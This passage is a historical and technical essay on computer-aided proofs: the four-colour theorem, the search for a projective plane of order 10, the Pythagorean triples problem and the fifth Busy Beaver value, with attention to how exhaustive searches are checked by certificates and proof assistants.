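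Other critics question the result itself. In *Classical physics and early quantum theory* (1997), Robert Hudson separates classical mechanics from classical electromagnetism and argues that the mechanics is compatible with the black-body evidence. In *Newtonian gravity, quantum discontinuity and the determination of theory by evidence* (1997), Bonk regards this kind of derivation as a step in fitting a model to the data, one that gives the model little direct support.

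Even if these critics are right, the derivation shows that the observed radiation law, statistical equilibrium and continuous energies cannot all be true. This helped physicists decide which to give up, because they had more reason to doubt continuity than the other two. They also had separate evidence for energy steps, from the way solids absorb heat at low temperatures and later from the spectra of atoms. The derivation did not supply a new mechanics, which came only in 1925 and 1926. In that theory, the energies of a vibration are ½*h*ν, 1½*h*ν, 2½*h*ν and so on, still separated by Planck's steps of *h*ν, but the lowest energy is no longer zero.

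## How the four-colour theorem was proved by search and revision

Refutations can also guide the search for a proof, where the hypotheses are proposed proofs. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and two countries are neighbours only if they share a stretch of border, not just a point. Francis Guthrie, a former student of the London mathematician Augustus De Morgan, suggested this in 1852 after colouring the counties of England, but it took 124 years to prove.

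### The plan of the proof

There are infinitely many maps, so nobody can check them one at a time. The proof instead supposes that the theorem is false, so that some maps need five colours, and considers one of these with the fewest countries. Four colours are enough for every map with fewer countries. The proof aims to show that this smallest map cannot exist.

For example, suppose the smallest map that needs five colours contains a country with only three neighbours. Merging that country into one of its neighbours gives a map with fewer countries, so four colours are enough for the new map. When the country is restored, its neighbours use at most three of the four colours, which leaves one free for it. Four colours are therefore enough for the original map, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five. So the smallest map that needs five colours has no country with three neighbours.

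A *configuration* is a small cluster of neighbouring countries, specified by how many neighbours each country has and how the countries fit together. A *reducible configuration* is one that cannot occur in a smallest map needing five colours, such as a single country with three neighbours. An *unavoidable set* is a list of configurations at least one of which must occur in every map of the kind considered. If every configuration in an unavoidable set is reducible, the theorem follows, because a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain a configuration that cannot occur in it.

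The proof needs to consider only maps in which no more than three countries meet at any point. Where more than three meet, one can cover the point with a small new country, colour the map, and then shrink the new country back to a point.

### Kempe's proof and its mistake

Alfred Kempe, an English barrister, published the first attempt along these lines in 1879. He used Euler's formula to show that every map has a country with at most five neighbours (Wilson, 2016, *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*). Countries with two, three, four and five neighbours therefore form an unavoidable set, and Kempe tried to show that all four are reducible. If a country has two or three neighbours, at least one of the four colours is left for it.

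When a country has four neighbours, there may be no spare colour for it. Suppose the neighbours are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around it. The red neighbour and every country that can be reached from it by moving only between red and green countries form a *Kempe chain*. Swapping red and green throughout the chain never gives two neighbouring countries the same colour.

If the chain does not include the green neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour green and leaves red free for the middle country. If it does, the chain and the middle country form a closed loop, with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow neighbour on the other. No chain of blue and yellow countries can then connect those two neighbours, so swapping blue and yellow in the blue neighbour's chain turns that neighbour yellow and leaves blue free for the middle country.

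Five neighbours are harder. Suppose they are red, blue, green, yellow and blue, in that order. If no red–green chain joins the red and green neighbours, or no red–yellow chain joins the red and yellow ones, a single swap frees red. Otherwise both chains exist, and each forms part of a loop. The red–green loop separates the first blue neighbour from the yellow one, so Kempe swapped blue and yellow in the first blue neighbour's chain. The red–yellow loop separates the second blue neighbour from the green one, so he swapped blue and green in that neighbour's chain. Neither neighbour was still blue, so blue seemed to be free.

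In 1890 Percy Heawood, an English mathematician, showed that this step can fail. Each swap is valid alone, but the two loops may cross at a red country. The first swap can then turn a yellow country blue while the second turns a neighbouring green country blue. Heawood had refuted a step in Kempe's proof, but the theorem could still be true.

Much of Kempe's work remained valid. His set is unavoidable, and countries with two, three or four neighbours are reducible. Heawood also adapted the argument to prove that five colours are enough for every map. With five colours, the only difficult case is a country with five neighbours of five different colours, and one colour swap resolves it. Thomas, in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*, credits the five-colour theorem to Kempe.

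The gap was therefore only in one configuration, a country with five neighbours. Mathematicians could try to fill the gap by replacing that configuration with larger ones that include it, since these give more information about the surrounding map. They needed a way to test whether each new configuration was reducible and to prove that the new list was still unavoidable.

### Testing whether a configuration is reducible

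The American mathematician George Birkhoff developed a systematic test in 1913. His best-known example is the *Birkhoff diamond*, a cluster of four countries with five neighbours each. A country with five neighbours is called a pentagon, one with six a hexagon, and so on.

The left and right pentagons share a border, and the top and bottom pentagons each touch both of them. A ring of six countries, numbered clockwise from 1 to 6, surrounds the cluster. The top pentagon touches countries 1, 2 and 3, the right one touches 3 and 4, the bottom one touches 4, 5 and 6, and the left one touches 6 and 1.

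Suppose the smallest map needing five colours contains this diamond. The rest of the map has fewer countries, so four colours are enough for it. The ring can be coloured in 31 ways, counting colourings as the same if they differ only in the names of the colours. Sixteen of them extend directly to the diamond. If the ring is red, green, red, blue, red, green, for example, the top and bottom pentagons can be yellow, the right one green and the left one blue.

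The other 15 need swaps first. Suppose the ring is red, green, red, green, blue, green. The top, left and right pentagons each touch both red and green, which leaves only blue and yellow, but they all touch one another and so need three colours. The fix depends on where the red–blue chain from country 1 leads.

| Red–blue chain from country 1 | Effect of the swap on the ring | Top | Right | Bottom | Left |
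|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches neither 3 nor 5 | Country 1 turns blue | yellow | blue | yellow | red |
| Reaches 3 | Country 2 turns yellow | green | blue | red | yellow |
| Reaches 5 but not 3 | Country 3 turns blue | yellow | red | yellow | blue |

In the second row, the chain from 1 to 3 closes a loop that separates country 2 from countries 4 and 6. Country 2 can then change from green to yellow without affecting either of them. The three rows cover every possibility, so this ring colouring always leads to a colouring of the whole map. The same is true of the other 14 ring colourings, though some need several successive swaps, so the diamond is reducible.

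A computer can carry out this test in rounds. It first marks the ring colourings that extend directly. In each later round, it marks any colouring that a swap can turn into one already marked, however the chains connect outside the ring. It stops when a round marks nothing new. The configuration is *D-reducible* if every colouring has been marked by then, and otherwise it is not.

A configuration that fails this test may still be *C-reducible*. The investigator replaces the configuration with a simpler arrangement of countries. Colouring this smaller map can produce only some of the ring colourings, so only those need to lead to a colouring of the original map.

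Birkhoff's work led to many more reducible configurations. In 1922 Philip Franklin counted how countries could fit together without these configurations, and so proved that four colours are enough for every map with up to 25 countries. Øystein Ore and Joel Stemple raised the limit to 40 in 1968, with so many special cases that they left the full details in a library at Yale instead of publishing them. Such work could only cover maps up to some size, whereas an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would cover all maps.

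### Proving that a set is unavoidable

Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician who had worked on the problem since about 1935, invented *discharging*, the method for proving that a list is unavoidable. A mathematician using it gives each country a number, like an electrical charge, and moves charge between countries by fixed rules to show that every map must contain something on the list.

A country with *k* neighbours starts with a charge of 6 − *k*, so a pentagon has 1, a hexagon 0, a heptagon −1 and an octagon −2. The charges of all the countries in a map, counting the outside region as a country, always add up to 12. To see why, let the map have *F* countries, *E* borders and *V* meeting points.

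- Each border separates two countries, so the total charge is 6*F* − 2*E*.
- Three borders meet at each point and each border has two ends, so 3*V* = 2*E*.
- Euler's formula gives *F* − *E* + *V* = 2, and therefore 6*F* − 6*E* + 6*V* = 12.
- Since 6*V* = 4*E*, this becomes 6*F* − 2*E* = 12.

A traditional football has 12 pentagons and 20 hexagons, so its charges add up to 12 × 1 + 20 × 0 = 12. A positive total means at least one country has a positive charge, so every map has a country with at most five neighbours, as Kempe found.

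In 1904 Paul Wernicke, an American student in Göttingen, found a more detailed unavoidable set. Every map contains a country with at most four neighbours, a pentagon next to another pentagon, or a pentagon next to a hexagon. Discharging gives a short proof.

1. Suppose a map contains none of these. Then every neighbour of a pentagon has at least seven neighbours of its own, and so starts with a negative charge.
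2. Let each pentagon give one-fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbours. Every pentagon now has zero charge, and every hexagon still has zero.
3. A heptagon would need six pentagons around it to become positive. But two of those six would have to be next to each other, which step 1 excludes. At most three of its neighbours can be pentagons, so its charge is at most −1 + 3/5 = −2/5.
4. Larger countries also stay negative, for the same reason.
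5. No country has a positive charge, yet the total is still 12. This is impossible, so no such map exists.

Wernicke hoped his pairs would be reducible, which would have completed Kempe's proof. They were too small to be reducible, so the list had to contain larger configurations.

The rule that worked for Wernicke's list fails for many others. Suppose the list no longer includes a pentagon next to a hexagon. In a map with a pentagon surrounded by five hexagons, a rule that sends charge only to neighbouring countries with negative charge leaves that pentagon with its full unit. One repair is to add a configuration found in that neighbourhood to the list, provided it is reducible. The other is to change the rule so that the charge passes over the hexagons to countries farther away. The search for the final proof consisted largely of choosing between these repairs.

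### The cost of testing

Heesch became convinced that there was an unavoidable set of reducible configurations, all fairly small but very numerous. Wolfgang Haken, then a student at the University of Kiel, heard him lecture on this in 1948. Haken remembered an estimate of about ten thousand cases, of which Heesch had checked five hundred at roughly one a day.

The time needed for each case depends mainly on the number of countries in the surrounding ring. With four colours, a ring of *n* countries has 3ⁿ + 3 colourings if *n* is even and 3ⁿ − 3 if *n* is odd. Almost every pattern appears 24 times in this count, because there are 24 ways to assign colours to it. The exception is the pattern of two alternating colours, which exists only when *n* is even and appears 12 times. The number of essentially different colourings is therefore:

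- (3ⁿ − 9)/24 + 1 for even *n*
- (3ⁿ − 3)/24 for odd *n*

| Countries in the ring | Essentially different colourings |
|---|---|
| 6 | 31 |
| 8 | 274 |
| 10 | 2,461 |
| 12 | 22,144 |
| 13 | 66,430 |
| 14 | 199,291 |
| 18 | 16,142,521 |

Wilson's table gives 64,430 for a ring of 13, which is a misprint.

In the mid-1960s Karl Dürre, a mathematics graduate working with Heesch, wrote a program to test configurations for D-reducibility. A typical configuration with a ring of 12 took six hours on the University of Hanover's computer, and some with a ring of 13 took 16 to 61 hours. Heesch and Dürre estimated that all ten thousand cases could take 50,000 hours.

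E. F. Moore of the University of Wisconsin tried to find a map that needs five colours by building maps that avoided all the known reducible configurations. One of them contained no reducible configuration with a ring of 11 or less. An unavoidable set must have a member in every map, so any set that proves the theorem must include a configuration with a ring of at least 12. Moore's map thus refuted every set with only smaller rings, including Wernicke's, without anyone having to test each one.

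In 1970 Heesch tried a new discharging rule, which divided each pentagon's charge equally among its neighbours with negative charge. Some countries could still end up positive, but only in about 8,900 kinds of neighbourhood, with rings of up to 18 countries. This made the problem finite, and Heesch proposed to work through the cases one by one. Haken thought there were too many. Testing time grew about fourfold with each extra country in the ring. If a ring of 14 took 25 minutes on average, a ring of 18 would take 25 × 4⁴ = 6,400 minutes, or more than 100 hours. At 100 hours each, a thousand such cases would take a fast computer about eleven years.

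### The Shimamoto horseshoe

For a short time, it seemed that a single configuration might be enough to prove the theorem. Yoshio Shimamoto directed the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, where Heesch and Dürre had gone to use a more powerful machine. He showed that the theorem would follow if he could find one configuration with certain properties that was also D-reducible. On 30 September 1971 he found a candidate with a ring of 14, now known as the *Shimamoto horseshoe*.

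Heesch was visiting that day and recognised the horseshoe from his own list of D-reducible configurations. News of a proof began to spread, but Shimamoto asked for a new check. After 26 hours, the computer showed that the horseshoe was not D-reducible. This refuted Shimamoto's proposed proof, which depended entirely on that configuration, and exposed an error in Heesch's list.

### Revising the proof set, 1972 to 1976

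Most people working on the problem collected reducible configurations and hoped to assemble them into an unavoidable set. Haken decided instead to look first for an unavoidable set of configurations that were likely to be reducible, and to run the slow reducibility tests later, so that he would not use computer time on configurations that the final set did not need.

This plan required a cheap way to predict the result of a test. Heesch could judge by eye whether a configuration was reducible, and was right at least 80 per cent of the time. In 1971 he sent Haken a description of three obstacles:

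- a country in the configuration that touches four consecutive countries of the ring
- a country in the configuration that touches three countries of the ring that are not all next to one another
- two neighbouring pentagons that are attached to the rest of the configuration through only one other country

Nobody has proved that these obstacles make a configuration irreducible, but nobody has found a reducible configuration that contains one.

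Kenneth Appel, a mathematician at Illinois and an experienced programmer, heard Haken say in a lecture that experts considered the ideas impossible to program. Appel disagreed and offered to help. They began in late 1972 with *geographically good* configurations. By the definition reproduced in Celebratio Mathematica, a configuration is geographically good if any three outside neighbours of a country in it are consecutive. This condition excludes the first two obstacles on Heesch's list, and a program can check it quickly.

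The first runs showed that most countries left with a positive charge had a geographically good configuration of reasonable size nearby. They also produced an enormous printout in which many configurations appeared repeatedly. Appel and Haken changed the program, and a month later the second set of runs gave much less output. They then changed the program or the discharging rules about every two weeks, based on the problems in the previous run. After six months, they were confident that the method could produce a finite set in a reasonable time.

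Appel and Haken then spent more than a year proving that it would. To estimate the size of the full problem, they first solved it for maps in which no two pentagons are neighbours, which needed 47 configurations. They guessed that the general problem would be about fifty times as bad, which was too optimistic. In early 1975 they excluded the third obstacle as well, which only doubled the size of the set. They later recalled that the program had by then begun to combine its rules into strategies better than those they would have tried.

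In late 1975 Haken and Appel ran into groups of hexagons that kept charge from leaving the pentagons. Haken decided to let the charge jump over the hexagons. Rewriting the program for this would have been a huge task, so they did the final version of the discharging by hand. This made it easier to change a rule whenever a problem appeared, and the improvements let them limit the rings to size 14 or less.

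During the first half of 1976, Haken looked for neighbourhoods where the current rules failed, and Appel tested the resulting configurations. John Koch, a graduate student, had written an efficient test for C-reducibility. He found that two simple kinds of replacement worked for 90 per cent of his configurations with a ring of 11, so the team did not program the more complicated kinds.

They also limited each test to 90 minutes on one computer or 30 minutes on a faster one. If a test had not shown a configuration to be reducible by then, they abandoned it and changed the discharging rules to use other configurations. Some of the abandoned configurations may have been reducible. When only one hypothesis is true, rejecting it by mistake can ruin the search. But many different sets of configurations could prove the four-colour theorem, so if they lost a good configuration, they usually only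 had to find a replacement.

At each stage, the hypothesis under test was that a particular list of configurations, with particular discharging rules, would prove the theorem. It could fail in two ways:

- A neighbourhood could keep a positive charge without containing any configuration on the list. The rules then did not prove that the list was unavoidable, although other rules might have done so.
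- A configuration on the list could fail its reducibility test. The list might still be unavoidable, but it did not prove the theorem.

Neither failure was evidence against the theorem. Only a map that needs five colours could refute it, and a configuration can fail a test even if no such map exists.

The set was complete by late June 1976, with 1,936 configurations and 487 discharging rules. Haken and his daughter Dorothea had helped to work through about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, and the computers had run for about 1,200 hours. Appel wrote on the department's blackboard, "Modulo careful checking it appears that four colors suffice." He and Haken announced the proof on 22 July. The version published in 1977 had 1,482 configurations, because they had removed repeats and any configuration that contained a smaller one on the list.

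The proof was exhaustive in two respects. The discharging argument covered every possible map, and each reducibility test accounted for every ring colouring that could arise. The search for the proof was not exhaustive, because Appel and Haken needed only one proof set that worked and never tried to examine them all.

Haken attributed his and Appel's success to working on the weakest part of the argument. They spent about nine-tenths of their time on the unavoidable set and one-tenth on reducibility, while their rivals did roughly the reverse. But Frank Allaire at the University of Waterloo, who had better reducibility methods, expected to finish within a few months, and Walter Stromquist at Harvard was expected to finish within a year. Haken's approach may have been faster, but other approaches would probably have succeeded too.

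### A new proof in 2026

Later proofs followed the same plan. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997), in *The Four-Colour Theorem*, reduced the list to 633 configurations. Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, used only D-reducible configurations, which are simpler to test, but needed 2,822 of them and tested more than 130,000 candidates to find them. About 90 per cent of the candidates were reducible by one test or the other, but only 43 per cent were D-reducible, so using only the simpler test meant rejecting many more.

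All these proofs show that a map contains at least one reducible configuration or a short ring of countries that also allows the map to be simplified. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, proved that the number of these configurations and rings grows in proportion to the size of the map, even if one counts only those that do not touch each other.

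The difficulty was in parts of the map where all the charges are zero after discharging. A huge map might have 12 pentagons and millions of hexagons. The earlier arguments give a reducible configuration where the charge is positive, which happens only near the pentagons. To find others away from the pentagons, the researchers needed a configuration made entirely of hexagons. Franklin had already shown that a hexagon surrounded by six hexagons is C-reducible, but it is not D-reducible. The researchers found a larger group of hexagons that is D-reducible.

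Many other arrangements also leave zero charge, and covering them all took thousands more configurations. The researchers used Steinberger's discharging rules and ran their code repeatedly to extend the list. The code found neighbourhoods that contained no configuration on the current list, and the researchers then had to look in each one for a new reducible configuration. They stopped when the code found no more.

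There were more than 2¹⁰⁰ neighbourhoods, too many to examine separately, so the code sorted them into groups and dealt with each group as a whole, making the groups smaller where necessary. The final list has 8,202 configurations, all D-reducible, with rings of up to 18 countries. It includes all of Steinberger's configurations. This is close to the scale of the problem Heesch faced in 1970, but a computer with 256 processor cores can now run all the checks in a couple of hours.

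In 2026, as in 1976, a reported neighbourhood refuted a proposed proof set and showed where to repair it. In 2026 the code found the failures and the rules stayed fixed, whereas Appel and Haken had found most of the final failures by hand and had changed their rules as well as their list.

The result also gives a faster way to colour a map. With only one guaranteed reducible configuration, a program has to simplify the map a little, colour what remains, and use colour swaps to restore what it removed. Each of these steps can involve the whole map, so the time grows with the square of the number of countries, *n*.

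The new algorithm removes a fixed share of the countries at once. It colours the smaller map in the same way, then restores the configurations and makes colour swaps across the whole map that help many configurations together. In the simplest version, the swaps are random. Because the configurations are D-reducible, at most 25 suitable swaps will turn any colouring of a ring into one that extends to the configuration inside. A configuration that is only C-reducible would not work, because the random swaps might produce a ring colouring from which no solution can be reached.

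The number of rounds of swaps grows with the logarithm of *n*, and the total time is O(*n* log *n*), meaning at most a constant times *n* log *n*. Ten times as many countries therefore take only slightly more than ten times as long. In late October, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) removed the logarithm in *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time*. The time is now proportional to *n*, and no algorithm's running time can grow more slowly, because colouring *n* countries takes at least *n* steps.

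*A Famous 174-Year-Old Math Problem Just Got Its Fastest Possible Solution* (Nield, 2026) quotes Mikkel Thorup, one of the researchers, as saying the method is efficient and much faster than earlier ones. The proofs establish this for sufficiently large maps but do not show how large a map must be before the difference appears. For the random version, the proof guarantees only a 1 in (3 × 2¹⁸)²⁵ chance, or about 1 in 10¹⁴⁷, that 25 swaps in a row all help a given configuration. The real chance may be far higher, but the proof does not depend on that.

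## Checking that an exhaustive search is complete and correct

When a search finds a solution, the solution is easy to check. Suppose the task is to divide the numbers 1 to 4 into two groups so that neither group contains two numbers and their sum. The two numbers may be the same, so 1 and 2 cannot be together. The groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} work, and anyone can confirm this in seconds.

No such division exists for the numbers 1 to 5, but proving this takes an argument. If 1 is in group A, then 2 must be in group B, because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be in A, because 2 + 2 = 4. Since 1 and 4 are in A, both 3 and 5 must be in B, because 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 4 = 5. But then B contains 2, 3 and 5, which is not allowed because 2 + 3 = 5. Starting with 1 in B leads to the same contradiction with the groups swapped.

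When a search is too long for one person to follow, a sceptic can ask three separate questions about it:

- Do the cases cover every possibility? Here there are two cases, 1 in A and 1 in B.
- Is the decision about each case correct? Here each number's place must follow from the places of earlier ones.
- If a computer did the work, did the program do what its description says? A sound method does not help if a programming error makes the computer skip a case.

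### Mistakes in the 1976 proof

In their proof of the four-colour theorem, Appel and Haken used discharging, done by hand, to show that their list of cases was complete, and used computer tests of reducibility to decide each case.

Appel and Haken had five weeks to check the proof before Appel left for France, so their children helped. Wilson recounts that Laurel Appel went through 700 pages of working and found about 800 mistakes in a month. Most were typing errors, and she corrected all but about fifty herself. Haken recalled that the repairs then took only five days.

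He regarded this as a sign of stability. A faulty configuration would affect only the neighbourhoods that relied on it, and Appel and Haken could usually replace it, as they had during the search. This was a good reason to expect that they could repair any remaining mistakes, but it did not show that there were none.

The journal divided the refereeing between two experts. Frank Allaire, who had been close to a proof of his own, examined the reducibility tests, and Jean Mayer examined the discharging. Appel spent much of his time in France going through the argument with Mayer step by step. This helped Mayer follow it but made his check less independent.

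In the early 1980s, rumours spread that the proof contained a serious error. Ulrich Schmidt, a German engineering student, had found a mistake while checking some of the details, and Haken needed two weeks to correct it. Wilson reports no other significant error, only a wrongly drawn configuration and a few misprints. Appel and Haken explained Schmidt's discovery in a 1986 article and published a corrected, book-length version of the proof in 1989.

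### A proof written for computers to check

In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to convince themselves that the four-colour theorem was true by reading the 1976 proof, but gave up after about a week. They explained in *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (1996) that repeating the reducibility tests would have meant writing new programs and typing in almost 1,500 configurations. They were more worried about the discharging, which was extremely complicated, and as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it.

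They decided it would be easier and more fun to find their own proof using the same general approach, and this took them a year. Their proof uses 633 configurations and only 32 discharging rules, compared with 487 rules in the 1976 proof. A large configuration can wrap around part of a map and meet itself, which had caused Appel and Haken much trouble, and the new proof avoids this problem.

The main improvement was in how others could check the proof. The researchers wrote out the longest part of the discharging argument in about 13,000 machine-readable lines. A person can check any one line, and a program can check them all in about 20 minutes. The reducibility tests took about three hours on a workstation of the time. Two independent programs ran them, and the researchers compared some of the numbers both calculated. Separate programs are unlikely to contain the same coding error, though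 they would share any mistake in the mathematics behind them.

Robertson and colleagues made their programs and data public, but said readers still had to take on faith that the hardware and the compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, worked correctly. They argued that a computer error that appeared identically on every system was far less likely than a human error in the same amount of checking. But they conceded that a program is much harder to verify than a written proof of the same length.

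### What the formal proof removed

The French computer scientist Georges Gonthier dealt with that difficulty in 2004 by using Coq, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Coq can also run programs as part of a proof. One can write a program that tests configurations, prove that any configuration it reports as reducible is reducible, and then run it on all 633, without having to compare the program with the mathematics by eye.

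Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* explains that checking the proof in Coq removed its two weakest links, the manual checking of the mathematical argument and of the programs. Readers still have to trust the processor, the operating system, Coq and the compiler that Coq depends on. None of these was made for the four-colour theorem, and people test them constantly on other work. Coq can also write out the proof's logical steps so that someone can check them independently.

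Readers must also check that the formal statement means what they think it means, because Coq cannot detect a definition that is precise but wrong. For example, if the definition of neighbours left out countries that share a curved border, Coq could accept a proof of a weaker theorem. The definitions of a map and its colouring take up about 30 lines, and the definition of the real numbers about 200. According to Gonthier, nobody needs to review the other 60,000 or so lines for correctness.

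### Whether a person must be able to follow a proof

In 1979 the American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the 1976 proof was not a proof in the ordinary sense. A proof should be *surveyable*, meaning that mathematicians can check it themselves. Nobody could do this with the reducibility tests. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take a person about five years of full-time work. Tymoczko concluded that the computer filled a gap in the proof with the results of an experiment, so anyone who accepted the theorem was changing the meaning of "proof".

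Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. The mathematician Ted Swart, who had worked with Allaire, pointed out that people get tired and make slips, while computers do not get tired. The 800 mistakes in Appel and Haken's pages support him. But a computer will repeat a programming error in every case, so Swart's point applies only once someone has verified the program.

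Gonthier's proof provides that verification, but it is no more surveyable than the earlier ones. Tymoczko's objection still applies to the kind of knowledge the proof gives, because that knowledge depends partly on a machine having worked properly, but the objection is no longer a strong reason to doubt the theorem. Secco and Pereira (2017) trace how Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments entered the dispute, and argue that the distinction can dissolve some of the alleged problems.

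Ian Stewart, a British mathematician and popular writer, complained instead that the proof shows that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations exists but not why there should be one, which makes the answer look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". More checking cannot resolve this complaint, because verifying the cases does not explain why such a set exists.

### A search whose records are gone

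A *finite projective plane* is an arrangement of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet at exactly one point. The smallest has order 2, with seven points, seven lines and three points on each line. A plane of order 10 would have 111 points, 111 lines and 11 points on each line. Ten was the smallest order for which mathematicians could not determine from theory whether a plane exists.

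In 1989 Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz reported a computer search that found no projective plane of order 10. They represented a plane as a table of 111 rows and 111 columns, with a 1 wherever a line contains a point. Earlier work had shown that any such table must produce at least one of three patterns, and previous searches had ruled out two of them. For the third, Lam's team started from 66 possible corners of the table. They excluded 21 by argument, extended the other 45 into about 640,000 larger pieces, and showed that none of these could be extended to a complete table.

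The main computer, a Cray, seemed to have finished on 11 November 1988. A colleague then checked for a record of every piece of the search and found one piece that the program had been unable to handle because a data structure was too small. The team finished that piece on 29 November. Lam also expected two or three undetected hardware errors, since such machines reportedly made about one every thousand hours. Such an error could remove a branch of the search without leaving any sign. He called the result experimental and asked for independent verification.

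David Roy repeated the search in 2011 and again found no plane. Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, repeated it using a different method and found that both earlier searches had miscounted the larger pieces. The 1989 counts were wrong for eight of the 45 corners. Seven were too high, which might only have meant unnecessary work. For the eighth, Lam's team reported 5,958 pieces instead of 8,040, so their search may have missed about 2,000. Their total was still close, at 639,624 instead of 639,075, because the errors nearly cancelled.

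Nobody can find out what went wrong, because the code and data from both earlier searches are no longer available. The conclusion was right, but anyone checking either search would have to redo it from scratch.

### Certificates that others can check

Bright and colleagues used a *SAT solver*, a program that tries to satisfy a list of logical conditions on yes-or-no variables. Each variable stood for one position in the table, and one kind of condition prevented two lines from sharing two points. If the conditions cannot all hold, the solver can produce a *certificate*, a chain of deductions that ends in a contradiction, like the argument about the numbers 1 to 5. A simpler program can check each deduction, so nobody has to trust the solver.

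Researchers had already used certificates to settle a larger version of that number problem. A *Pythagorean triple* is a set of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups with no complete triple in either, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. There are more than 10²³⁵⁵ ways to divide the numbers from 1 to 7,825, so the proof had to rule them out in large classes.

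1. A program of 19 lines wrote down the conditions. Each triple must have at least one number in group A and at least one in group B.
2. The researchers simplified the problem. If a number belongs to only one triple, one can place it last, in whichever group keeps that triple apart, so the triple can be ignored. Repeating this step reduced the numbers to consider from 6,494 to 3,745. Since the groups are interchangeable, the researchers could also put 2,520 in group A.
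3. Another program split the problem into a million cases, each of which fixed the groups of between 12 and 49 numbers.
4. A SAT solver showed that every case was impossible and wrote a certificate for each.
5. To check coverage, a solver looked for a division that belonged to none of the million cases and certified that there was none.

The search took about two days on 800 processors. The certificates came to almost 200 terabytes, too much to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file that describes the cases. A sceptic can use it to regenerate the certificates in about 13,000 processor-hours and check them in another 16,000. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a further check by a program that had itself been formally proved correct. The program took 12 minutes to confirm that the cases covered every possibility, and 2,608 days of processor time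 to confirm that they were all impossible. The translation of the problem into logic still had to be checked separately, which a sceptic can do by reading the 19-line program that produced it.

The search also partly explains why the limit is 7,825. If 2,520 is in group A, every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824 has 5,180 and 5,865 in A, and 625 and 7,800 in B. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot go in either group. But the search shows that those four numbers must be in those groups only by checking a million cases, so Stewart's complaint applies here too.

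For the plane of order 10, the certificates for the hardest pattern took up about 121 terabytes. Those for another pattern took up about one terabyte, according to *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020). A sceptic can download the code, regenerate the certificates and check them with a separate program. But the certificates prove only that certain logical conditions cannot be satisfied. A sceptic must also check the scripts that produced the conditions and the theorem that every plane of order 10 leads to one of the three patterns. Neither had a formal proof in 2020.

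### Machines that no method could decide

A *Turing machine* is a simple model of a computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing 0s and 1s. A machine with five states follows a table of ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry either specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, or is blank, which makes the machine stop. The *fifth Busy Beaver value* is the largest number of steps that any such machine can take before it stops, starting from a tape of 0s.

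In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this is the maximum requires showing that every other machine either stops within that many steps or never stops. Alan Turing had proved that no single method can decide for every machine whether it stops, so nobody could be sure in advance that any set of methods would be enough.

There are about 16.7 trillion possible tables. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how to cover them with 181,385,789 machines. The search starts with an empty table and fills in an entry only when the machine reaches it. If the first entry is an instruction to write 0, move right and stay in the same state, the machine will move right forever and never use the other nine entries. One decision therefore covers all 21⁹, or about 794 billion, tables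 with this first entry. The search also treats machines that differ only in state names as one.

Programs called *deciders* then try to determine whether each machine ever stops. Most look for a set of situations that includes the start, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops. For example, suppose that whenever a machine reads a 0 in state A, it writes a 1, moves right and stays in A. If it starts in state A with only 0s under it and to its right, the same is true after every step, so it never stops.

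Earlier Busy Beaver results were hard to check. In 1983 Allen Brady settled the last machines for the fourth Busy Beaver value by studying printouts until he was satisfied that none would stop. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that left 43 five-state machines undecided, but the program was about 6,000 lines of undocumented code.

In 2022 Tristan Stérin started an online project, bbchallenge, with a public database that showed which machines were still undecided. Each of these machines was a counterexample to the idea that the existing deciders were enough, so contributors designed new deciders. The project accepted a decider only if it had a written proof of correctness and someone else had reproduced it with matching results.

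In 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a proof in Coq that used this work and added new deciders. The first version left 82 machines undecided, the next left one, and the third left none. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, so no computer could have found the pattern by running the machine one step at a time.

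This proof answers all three of the sceptic's questions because Coq checks the list of machines, the decision about each one and the programs that made the decisions. A sceptic can run it in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Blanchard and colleagues say anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only one file of 121 lines, which contains the definitions and the theorem. The proof adds one widely accepted assumption to Coq's rules, that two functions are equal if they give the same result for every input.

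For six states, a complete list of machines may not be enough to finish the search. In 2025 about 1,200 machines were still undecided. One of them, Antihydra, depends on a sequence that starts at 8. Each even number x is followed by 3x/2 and each odd x by (3x − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. The machine stops only if, at some point, the sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. According to a probability estimate, this is extraordinarily unlikely, but Blanchard and colleagues knew of no proof that it never happens.

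## Searching for mathematical conjectures and for their counterexamples

Mathematicians sometimes use computers to search for a *conjecture* (a general statement that may be true), or for a case that refutes one, rather than for a proof.

### Graffiti and its store of graphs

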